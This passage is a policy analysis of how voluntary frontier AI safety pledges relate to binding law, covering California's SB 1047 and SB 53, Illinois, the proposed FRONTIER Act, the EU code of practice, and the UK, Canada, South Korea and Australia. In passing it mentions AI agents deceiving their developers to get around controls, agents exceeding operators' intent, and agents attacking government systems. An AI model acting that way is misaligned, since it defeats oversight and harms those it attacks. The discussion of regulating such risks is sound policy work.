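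| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer explains why it released the model | Developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has this ability | No specific rule |
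| Who can update the law's scope | New state board | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a first fine could have reached about $10 million even for the cheapest model. Those fines would have been for causing harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 also punishes a missing report. But a $1 million fine is only about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company SB 53 can fine, and much less for the largest developers.

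In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". This concern doesn't explain the difference between the two bills very well, because SB 53 has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties. He also wanted a law to rest on better evidence about what AI systems can do. The passages the committee quotes don't mention the companies' pledges. Newsom pointed to guidance that a federal institute was still developing, so he gave some weight to measures without penalties. But he also wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

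The experts' advice explains some of what was lost. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, their recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had vetoed, but contained no serious discussion of legal liability. The experts did favour independent evaluation, and the version of SB 53 that the Assembly committee approved by 10 votes to 0 included audits. Lawmakers later removed the audits and most of the fine to meet opponents' concerns.

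Critics of pledges could argue that the companies' frameworks gave lawmakers an easy fallback. That is plausible for the ban on releasing dangerous models, since a duty to publish a framework at least looks like a substitute. It is less plausible for audits, because the companies had not jointly promised any. In the objections that the committee quotes, the business associations do not claim that pledges make legal duties unnecessary. They asked for lighter duties on other grounds, and probably would have done so without any pledges.

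### A rule that the company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. The company decides what to promise, and the state can fine it for breaking those promises.

Suppose two companies each discover that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. One has promised in its framework not to release such a model without a particular safeguard, and the other has promised to weigh the risks against the benefits. If both weigh the risks and then release their models without the safeguard, only the first has broken its framework and can be fined, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less.

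A company can also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text of SB 53 appears to allow a company to revise its framework, release a model under the new rules and publish the revision a few weeks later. The law also does little to restrict a company that is open about its changes. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause. Even if that promise had been part of a framework under SB 53, Anthropic could have withdrawn it legally by publishing the new policy with its reasons.

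Still, this is an improvement on a pledge. Wildeford notes that companies often make bold promises while the public is watching and quietly drop them later. SB 53 makes that illegal for promises about catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks or how the company manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

These rules avoid two weaknesses of consumer law. California's Attorney General needs to show only that a large developer broke its framework or misled people about the risk, not that this could have affected customers' choices. The Attorney General can also seek a fine for a first violation. But enforcement depends on that office, because nobody else can bring such a case.

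That office may also struggle to detect violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report violations, but late amendments removed protection for outside contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities.

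Illinois addresses this problem with audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor may catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a compliance audit can't do much about a framework that promises too little.

### Where the laws exceed the pledges and where they fall short

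The state laws bind companies that never signed a pledge, including any future developer that passes the thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. None of the joint pledges requires anything comparable. CSIS points out that SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, whom the Seoul commitments do not mention.

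However, SB 53 requires less than the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. Companies only have to describe how they review risks and safeguards when they decide whether to release a model. A company that copies its Seoul promise into its framework must keep the promise until it revises the framework, but it doesn't have to copy the promise.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The July 2025 version of the bill covered any unauthorised access to model weights. The signed law covers such access only if it results in death or injury, so a developer whose most dangerous model was stolen might have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone would usually fall outside the definition too. The main exceptions are when the damage is catastrophic, or when the agent deceives its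 own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. People might expect such a law to cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but whether it did would depend on details like these.

These gaps matter less if lawmakers keep adding to the laws. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. Only the legislature can change them, so they may still fall behind the technology. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, although Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him admitting that the bill "does a little, not enough". About nine months after he signed it, Illinois added compulsory audits. Michigan is considering audits too, though its bill is not close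 to passing. It would have looked like ossification if other states had copied SB 53 unchanged.

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's rules, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that reflected what companies already did became law. Defenders of pledges can argue that lawmakers learn from voluntary practice what they can pass. Critics can reply that companies then control what becomes law through what they choose to do voluntarily. The Illinois audits are some evidence against the critics, but no state has yet adopted SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have cost companies much more than an audit.

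### Which companies wanted the laws

Anthropic is the only frontier developer that the Assembly committee lists as a supporter of SB 53. The committee lists no frontier developer as an opponent, but it does list industry associations such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. A company that doesn't want to oppose a safety bill in public can let an association do it, so a company's absence from the list of opponents is not good evidence that it was neutral.

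Anthropic's support fits Denicolò's model, in which a company that has already adopted a practice wants the government to require it of everyone. Backing this bill is weaker evidence of good intentions than backing a law that required something new and expensive, because the bill would have changed little for Anthropic. The company wrote that the duties would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. It also praised the new bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

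OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. A single, possibly milder set of rules has its own appeal, but the state laws may also help explain the change. A developer that already has to publish a framework in three states gives up little by accepting the same duty nationwide. If this explanation is right, pledges helped produce state laws, which made companies more willing to accept a federal one.

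SB 53 lets companies avoid duplicate duties, but only for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, so a weaker pledge would not qualify. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules, and breaking them counts as breaking California law. Even federal guidance without penalties could therefore become enforceable against a company that chose to follow it.

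Lawyers already advise companies to expect voluntary standards to become law. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers at the American firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore suggest that developers who join the federal scheme for reviewing new models early may be able to influence later mandatory rules. This gives companies a reason to take part even if they expect regulation, and a chance to make the rules easier on themselves.

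### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would bring several of the state duties into federal law. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments.

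The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No company has pledged to accept such a power. It would restore part of what California lost with SB 1047, which would have made developers check for unreasonable risk before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would instead have to recognise an imminent danger and intervene, which may happen too late if officials learn about the danger only from the developer's incident report.

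Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan's revision would require more incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Anthropic's framework already has a threshold for automated AI research, so this could become another subject to move from a company's policy into law. Obernolte has yet to accept the changes, and without him the bill could lose some of its Republican support.

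Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House in November. He now wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines for violations. That plan is closer to SB 1047 than to the law he got passed, which suggests he sees SB 53 as a first step.

### Whether the laws would have passed anyway

California's legislature passed SB 1047 after companies had made both the White House and the Seoul pledges. The pledges evidently hadn't satisfied most legislators, which is good evidence against crowding out there. But the bill's passage also weakens the case for the baseline effect, because legislators willing to pass the stricter bill would probably have tried again after the veto even without pledges to build on.

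The best evidence that the pledges influenced the second attempt, SB 53, comes from its backers. Wiener's office lists voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and says SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, described it the same way. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

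After the veto, Wiener and his allies had a reason to present the new bill as a modest one that asked companies to do what they had already promised, so they may have exaggerated how much of it came from the pledges. But if that argument won over hesitant legislators or the governor, the pledges did make the law easier to pass, even if its drafters could have written the same text without them.

SB 53 also had other sources. SB 1047 already required developers to write safety protocols, and the Assembly committee mentions that bill, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report as inspirations for SB 53. The idea of legally requiring a safety plan therefore probably didn't come from the pledges. Their more distinctive contribution was published examples, which let lawmakers require a framework without specifying what a good one contains. That made the law easier to write and for companies to accept,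 but it also lets companies set their own standards.

Without the pledges, Newsom might have vetoed a second bill, signed a similar one, or signed a stricter one because no milder template was available. The critics' argument depends on the third possibility, which seems the least likely. He had already rejected a strict bill when the alternative was no law, and industry lobbying weakened SB 53 even though it was milder to begin with. The pledges probably made California's law somewhat more likely to pass, and they may have made it less specific.

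The pledges influenced Illinois's SB 315 less directly, mainly through the California and New York laws on which lawmakers modelled it. Its most important addition, the yearly audit, went beyond anything that companies had jointly promised at the time, so in Illinois at least, the pledges did not limit what the law required.

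## How pledges fare when binding law is threatened or already in place

When Senator Wiener introduced SB 53, companies knew that California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill and might do so again. Political scientists call this kind of pressure the *shadow of hierarchy*, the credible prospect that a government will impose rules if an industry doesn't restrain itself. "Hierarchy" here means the state's power to give orders.

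In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert examined whether the threat of legislation led to voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. They found that it prompted companies to regulate themselves, but that the threat was weak while companies carried out the agreements, because the agreements had already averted a law. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attributed to different market incentives.

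### How a pledge can remove the threat behind it

A threat to legislate is most credible while a bill is moving through parliament. Officials have drafted it, parliament has set aside time for it and its supporters are paying attention. Companies know that if the government drops the bill in return for a pledge, it will have to secure all of this again before it can renew the threat.

Suppose keeping a pledge costs a company 3, a law would cost it 20, and no law will pass as long as the company keeps the pledge. While a bill is before parliament, breaking the pledge brings a 40% chance of the law, or an expected cost of 8, so the company keeps the pledge. Once the government has dropped the bill, the chance falls to 5% and the expected cost to 1, so the company does better by breaking the pledge. But if customers reward the company with 2.5 for keeping the pledge, the net cost of keeping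 it is only 0.5, and the company does better by keeping it even after the bill is dropped.

The last case shows how market incentives could lead to different outcomes in two industries facing the same threat of law. This is a bad sign for frontier AI pledges, which mostly cover precautions that customers can't see and so probably depend more on that threat.

Even a credible threat of legislation can fail. The European Commission threatened to legislate on intermodal transport, which moves the same containers by ship, rail and road. People in the industry believed the threat, and public authorities had a fairly high degree of control over the industry's own rule-making. Niclas Meyer, in a London School of Economics paper, finds it puzzling that the threat still didn't have the effect that the theory predicts.

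### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union had largely decided to pass an AI law before it offered companies a pledge. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first White House commitments, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Its rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products, began to apply on 2 August 2025.

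Every provider of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, count as posing *systemic risk*. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

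A company can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

A company joins the code when someone senior enough to bind it signs a form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then concentrates on checking whether the company follows the code, which makes supervision simpler for both sides. The FAQ also says that a signatory may withdraw at any time, or may leave out a chapter if it proves in some other way that it meets the duties that chapter covers.

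A company that doesn't sign the code has to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what it is doing instead and how that satisfies the Act. It might do this with a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about it. Refusing the code is therefore legal but inconvenient, whereas a company that refuses a White House pledge loses some goodwill at most.

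By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign at all, according to *AI Act*, a guide to the code by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Meta had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, neither of which gave any authority the power to check whether it complied. But Meta complained that the code went beyond the Act, and refusing to sign did not free it from any legal duty, so its choices may not mean that it makes promises only when nobody can verify them.

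In April 2026, the European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the code of practice. By September, eight were no longer listed, none of them a frontier developer, and one new signatory had been added. The Commission gives no reason for the change. The AI Act still applies to any model provider that leaves the code, so leaving it matters less than withdrawing from an ordinary pledge.

### The first months of enforcement

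The duties applied for a year before the Commission could penalize violations, starting on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

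The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. An incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and that a request doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers.

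It is too early to tell whether signing the code earns a company gentler treatment. The requests about training data went to companies that had stayed out of the informal talks. This resembles the American programme on toxic chemicals, whose participants seem to have received less scrutiny from inspectors. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models also received requests. Signatories were probably among them, since most of the leading Western developers have signed the code.

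The code could also weaken the law less visibly. The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and the code spells out what counts as doing so. An industry that lost an argument over the statute can therefore try again while the code is being drafted. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that model providers "obtained important concessions" in the final text. He also said members of Parliament had secured protections for copyright and fundamental rights.

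Any concession in the code can affect companies that never signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, concludes from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. A code that is too lenient may become the practical standard for everyone. This would be a limited form of crowding out, since the duties would still exist but require less.

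Still, the code's terms were not limited to what the least willing company would accept, as those of a joint pledge tend to be. Meta would have legal duties whether or not it signed, so the drafters could publish terms that it rejected. A legal duty may also help to attract signatures. The first list of signatories to the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 organisations, compared with 16 for the White House commitments, although the labelling rules affect many more companies.

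A law can also be delayed after it has passed. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The frontier pledges probably did not cause the delay, because they mainly cover the most capable models, and the EU did not postpone the duties for those.

### What the code took from earlier pledges

Under the safety and security chapter, a company has to write a safety framework, keep it up to date, identify systemic risks and work out scenarios in which they could occur. Drafting began in October 2024, five months after sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The Act's own list of duties for these models doesn't mention a framework, so the idea of setting out a company's whole approach in one document probably came from the Seoul pledge, or from the company policies on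 which that pledge was modelled.

Other similarities are weaker evidence of borrowing. The Act's requirement for adversarial testing resembles the red-teaming that companies promised in 2023, and its cybersecurity duty resembles their promise to protect model weights. But security experts recommended both practices long before any AI pledge, so lawmakers could have taken them from that advice.

California's law is also built around these frameworks, but it lets companies set their own standards in them. In the EU, companies have an underlying duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office can object that a framework commits them to too little.

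### The United Kingdom's missing bill

The United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023 and co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. A few weeks after Seoul, the Labour Party promised in its election manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour evidently still thought a law was necessary despite the Seoul pledge. It won the election that July, but by the start of December 2026 the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

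The technology department's remark that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" dates from the previous Conservative government. Labour's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has given other reasons for not legislating. At the party's 2026 conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

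John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains a model on their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that developers train in the United States or China and then offer in Britain.

Parliament put more and more pressure on ministers during the autumn:

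- On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the House of Commons about AI agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended. The government's own AI Security Institute had reported one or more of the incidents. He did not announce a frontier AI bill.
- A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.
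- More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, reports Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.
- On 23 September, Narayan wrote to the chairman of another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

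*Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, describes Britain's reliance on voluntary cooperation in place of a law. The AI Security Institute can test models because companies let it. Their cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

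Developers assured the select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session, and a regulator, separate from the institute, that can pause risky training and prohibit a model's release.

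Burnham set out the government's latest position on 30 November. He told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could cause significant harm, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His main proposal is an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will sign in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He has asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models. The bill he promised to pass deals with the cybersecurity of essential services and doesn't regulate frontier developers.

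The prime minister thinks AI could soon escape human control, but he is still asking companies to cooperate voluntarily. Neither he nor Narayan said that the companies' pledges had made a law unnecessary. The pledges may still discourage ministers from threatening a law, because companies could respond by withdrawing the access that Britain's testing institute depends on. The institute is respected and has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. No official has said so, however, and there are simpler explanations for the government's reliance on voluntary cooperation. The human rights committee found that the government had concentrated on economic growth, and most of the companies concerned have their headquarters abroad.

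Australia chose compulsory rules even though the developers were foreign. On 10 November 2026 its government announced a plan, not yet law, to make frontier AI companies operating there allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, with a new regulator to enforce the rules (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). By then AI agents from American laboratories had attacked Australian government bodies, which probably influenced ministers more than any promise could.

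### Canada and South Korea

In June 2022, before Canada had a voluntary code, its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a bill that also proposed privacy reforms. In September 2023 it launched a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, which it presented as a temporary measure until the act applied. Two months later the minister proposed amendments to extend the act to general-purpose systems, so the code had not made him less ambitious about regulation.

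The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, so it lapsed along with all other unfinished government bills. Without the code, the government might have felt more pressure to hurry. But the bill had already spent 15 months in Parliament when the code appeared, and the disputed privacy reforms attached to it gave opponents another reason to hold it up. The code was meant as a stopgap until there was a law, but it had no end date and remained in place for companies after the bill lapsed.

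South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and two of its largest companies, Naver and Samsung, signed the commitments. Seven months later, in December 2024, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Under the act, companies must label AI-generated content and take extra care with uses such as health care and hiring, and developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks.

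Korean lawmakers had been working on AI bills well before the summit. The act also promotes the country's AI industry, which made it easier for both main parties to support. It is not very strict, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The Assembly passed the act 12 days after impeaching the president, so a political crisis doesn't necessarily stop an AI law. Canada's bill was unlucky because the crisis there closed Parliament.

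### Comparing the four cases

| | Pledge | Threat of law | Outcome | Reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Code of practice, 2025 | Law already passed, with fines from August 2026 | Binding duties; first formal requests sent | The code helps companies comply with the law |
| United Kingdom | Bletchley, 2023; Seoul, 2024 | Manifesto promise, with no published bill | No frontier AI bill by 1 December 2026 | No bill "for the sake of doing a bill"; copyright law; international agreement |
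| Canada | Voluntary code, 2023 | Bill in Parliament since 2022 | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | The code was a bridge to the bill; the session ended |
| South Korea | Seoul, 2024 | Bills in the National Assembly | Law passed in December 2024 | Support for industry and public trust in AI |

The United Kingdom and South Korea are the most useful pair to compare because they hosted the same pledge in the same month. South Korea then passed a law and the United Kingdom didn't, so the pledge can't have decided the outcome by itself, but it may still have had an influence. If, for example, it cut the chance of a law from 80% to 70% in South Korea and from 40% to 30% in the United Kingdom, crowding out would have occurred in both countries, and the most likely result would still be a law in South Korea and none in the United Kingdom.

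The threat of law seems to predict whether a place ends up with binding law better than the pledge does. A law was certain in the EU, bills were under way in South Korea and Canada, and the United Kingdom had only a promise of legislation. But Canada ended up without a law, and four cases are far too few to separate the effect of the threat from other differences among them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI, warns that six cases can reveal patterns but not causes.

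The pledges also applied to different companies. Canada's code was for companies developing or managing generative AI, while the Seoul commitments were for leading developers. The four cases are not independent, either. Several American companies have to obey the EU's rules and have also made promises to the British government. If they apply the same safeguards everywhere, British ministers can get some of the benefit of the European law without passing their own, which might explain part of their delay.

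### Tying a pledge to a law

If a pledge tends to remove the threat behind it, its terms can be written to keep some of that threat in place. Governments have tried several ways of doing this with AI companies, but not the ones that would force legislators to decide:

| Feature | Problem it addresses | Tried with AI pledges? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties behind the pledge | The threat fades once companies have signed | Yes, in the EU |
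| Closer checks on companies that refuse | Refusing costs nothing | Yes, in the EU |
| Regular review of the terms | The standard becomes outdated | Yes, at least every two years for the EU code |
| Reporting by outsiders | Nobody can see whether companies keep their word | Partly, in the EU, the UK and the US |
| Expiry date | The pledge continues even if no law follows | No; the White House commitments of 2023 were interim but had no date |
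| Scheduled decision on legislation | A government can wait indefinitely | No |

An expiry date does little good unless something worse for the company happens on that date, because the company might otherwise be happy to see its pledge end. A legislature could, for example, vote now that the terms of a pledge will become compulsory in two years unless it decides otherwise. Opponents of regulation would then have to win a vote instead of just preventing one. This needs a majority at the start, and a legislature that has one might prefer to pass an ordinary law. But a delayed duty is easier to accept, because companies have time to prepare. In 2024, the EU set the dates when its duties and fines would take effect, and companies knew those dates when they signed the code.

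Outside reporting helps keep the threat of binding law credible only if the reports reach people who can act on them. The AI Security Institute learns a good deal, but it isn't a regulator. It could at least regularly publish a list of which companies let it test their models before release and which did not. The White House accord's weakness, by contrast, is that its auditors report to the companies' own boards.

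Reporting also works badly if companies fear being punished for honesty. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has proposed a partial solution. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and regulators could not use those reports to impose penalties but could still investigate independently. The committee also wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". In September, less than three months earlier, Anthropic had volunteered to admit embedded evaluators. If the committee took the idea from that promise, this is a small example of the baseline effect.

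A scheduled decision would be the easiest feature to add, because it needs no new law. When a government announces a pledge, it could set a date by which it will both publish what each company has done and say whether it will introduce a bill. It could still decide against a bill, but it would have to give reasons, which would make it much easier for researchers to tell whether the pledge was one of them. British ministers already have a similar deadline, because by convention they reply to a select committee's report within two months. They should therefore answer the request for an AI Safety and Security Bill by about 18 January 2027, even if they say only that they are still considering it.
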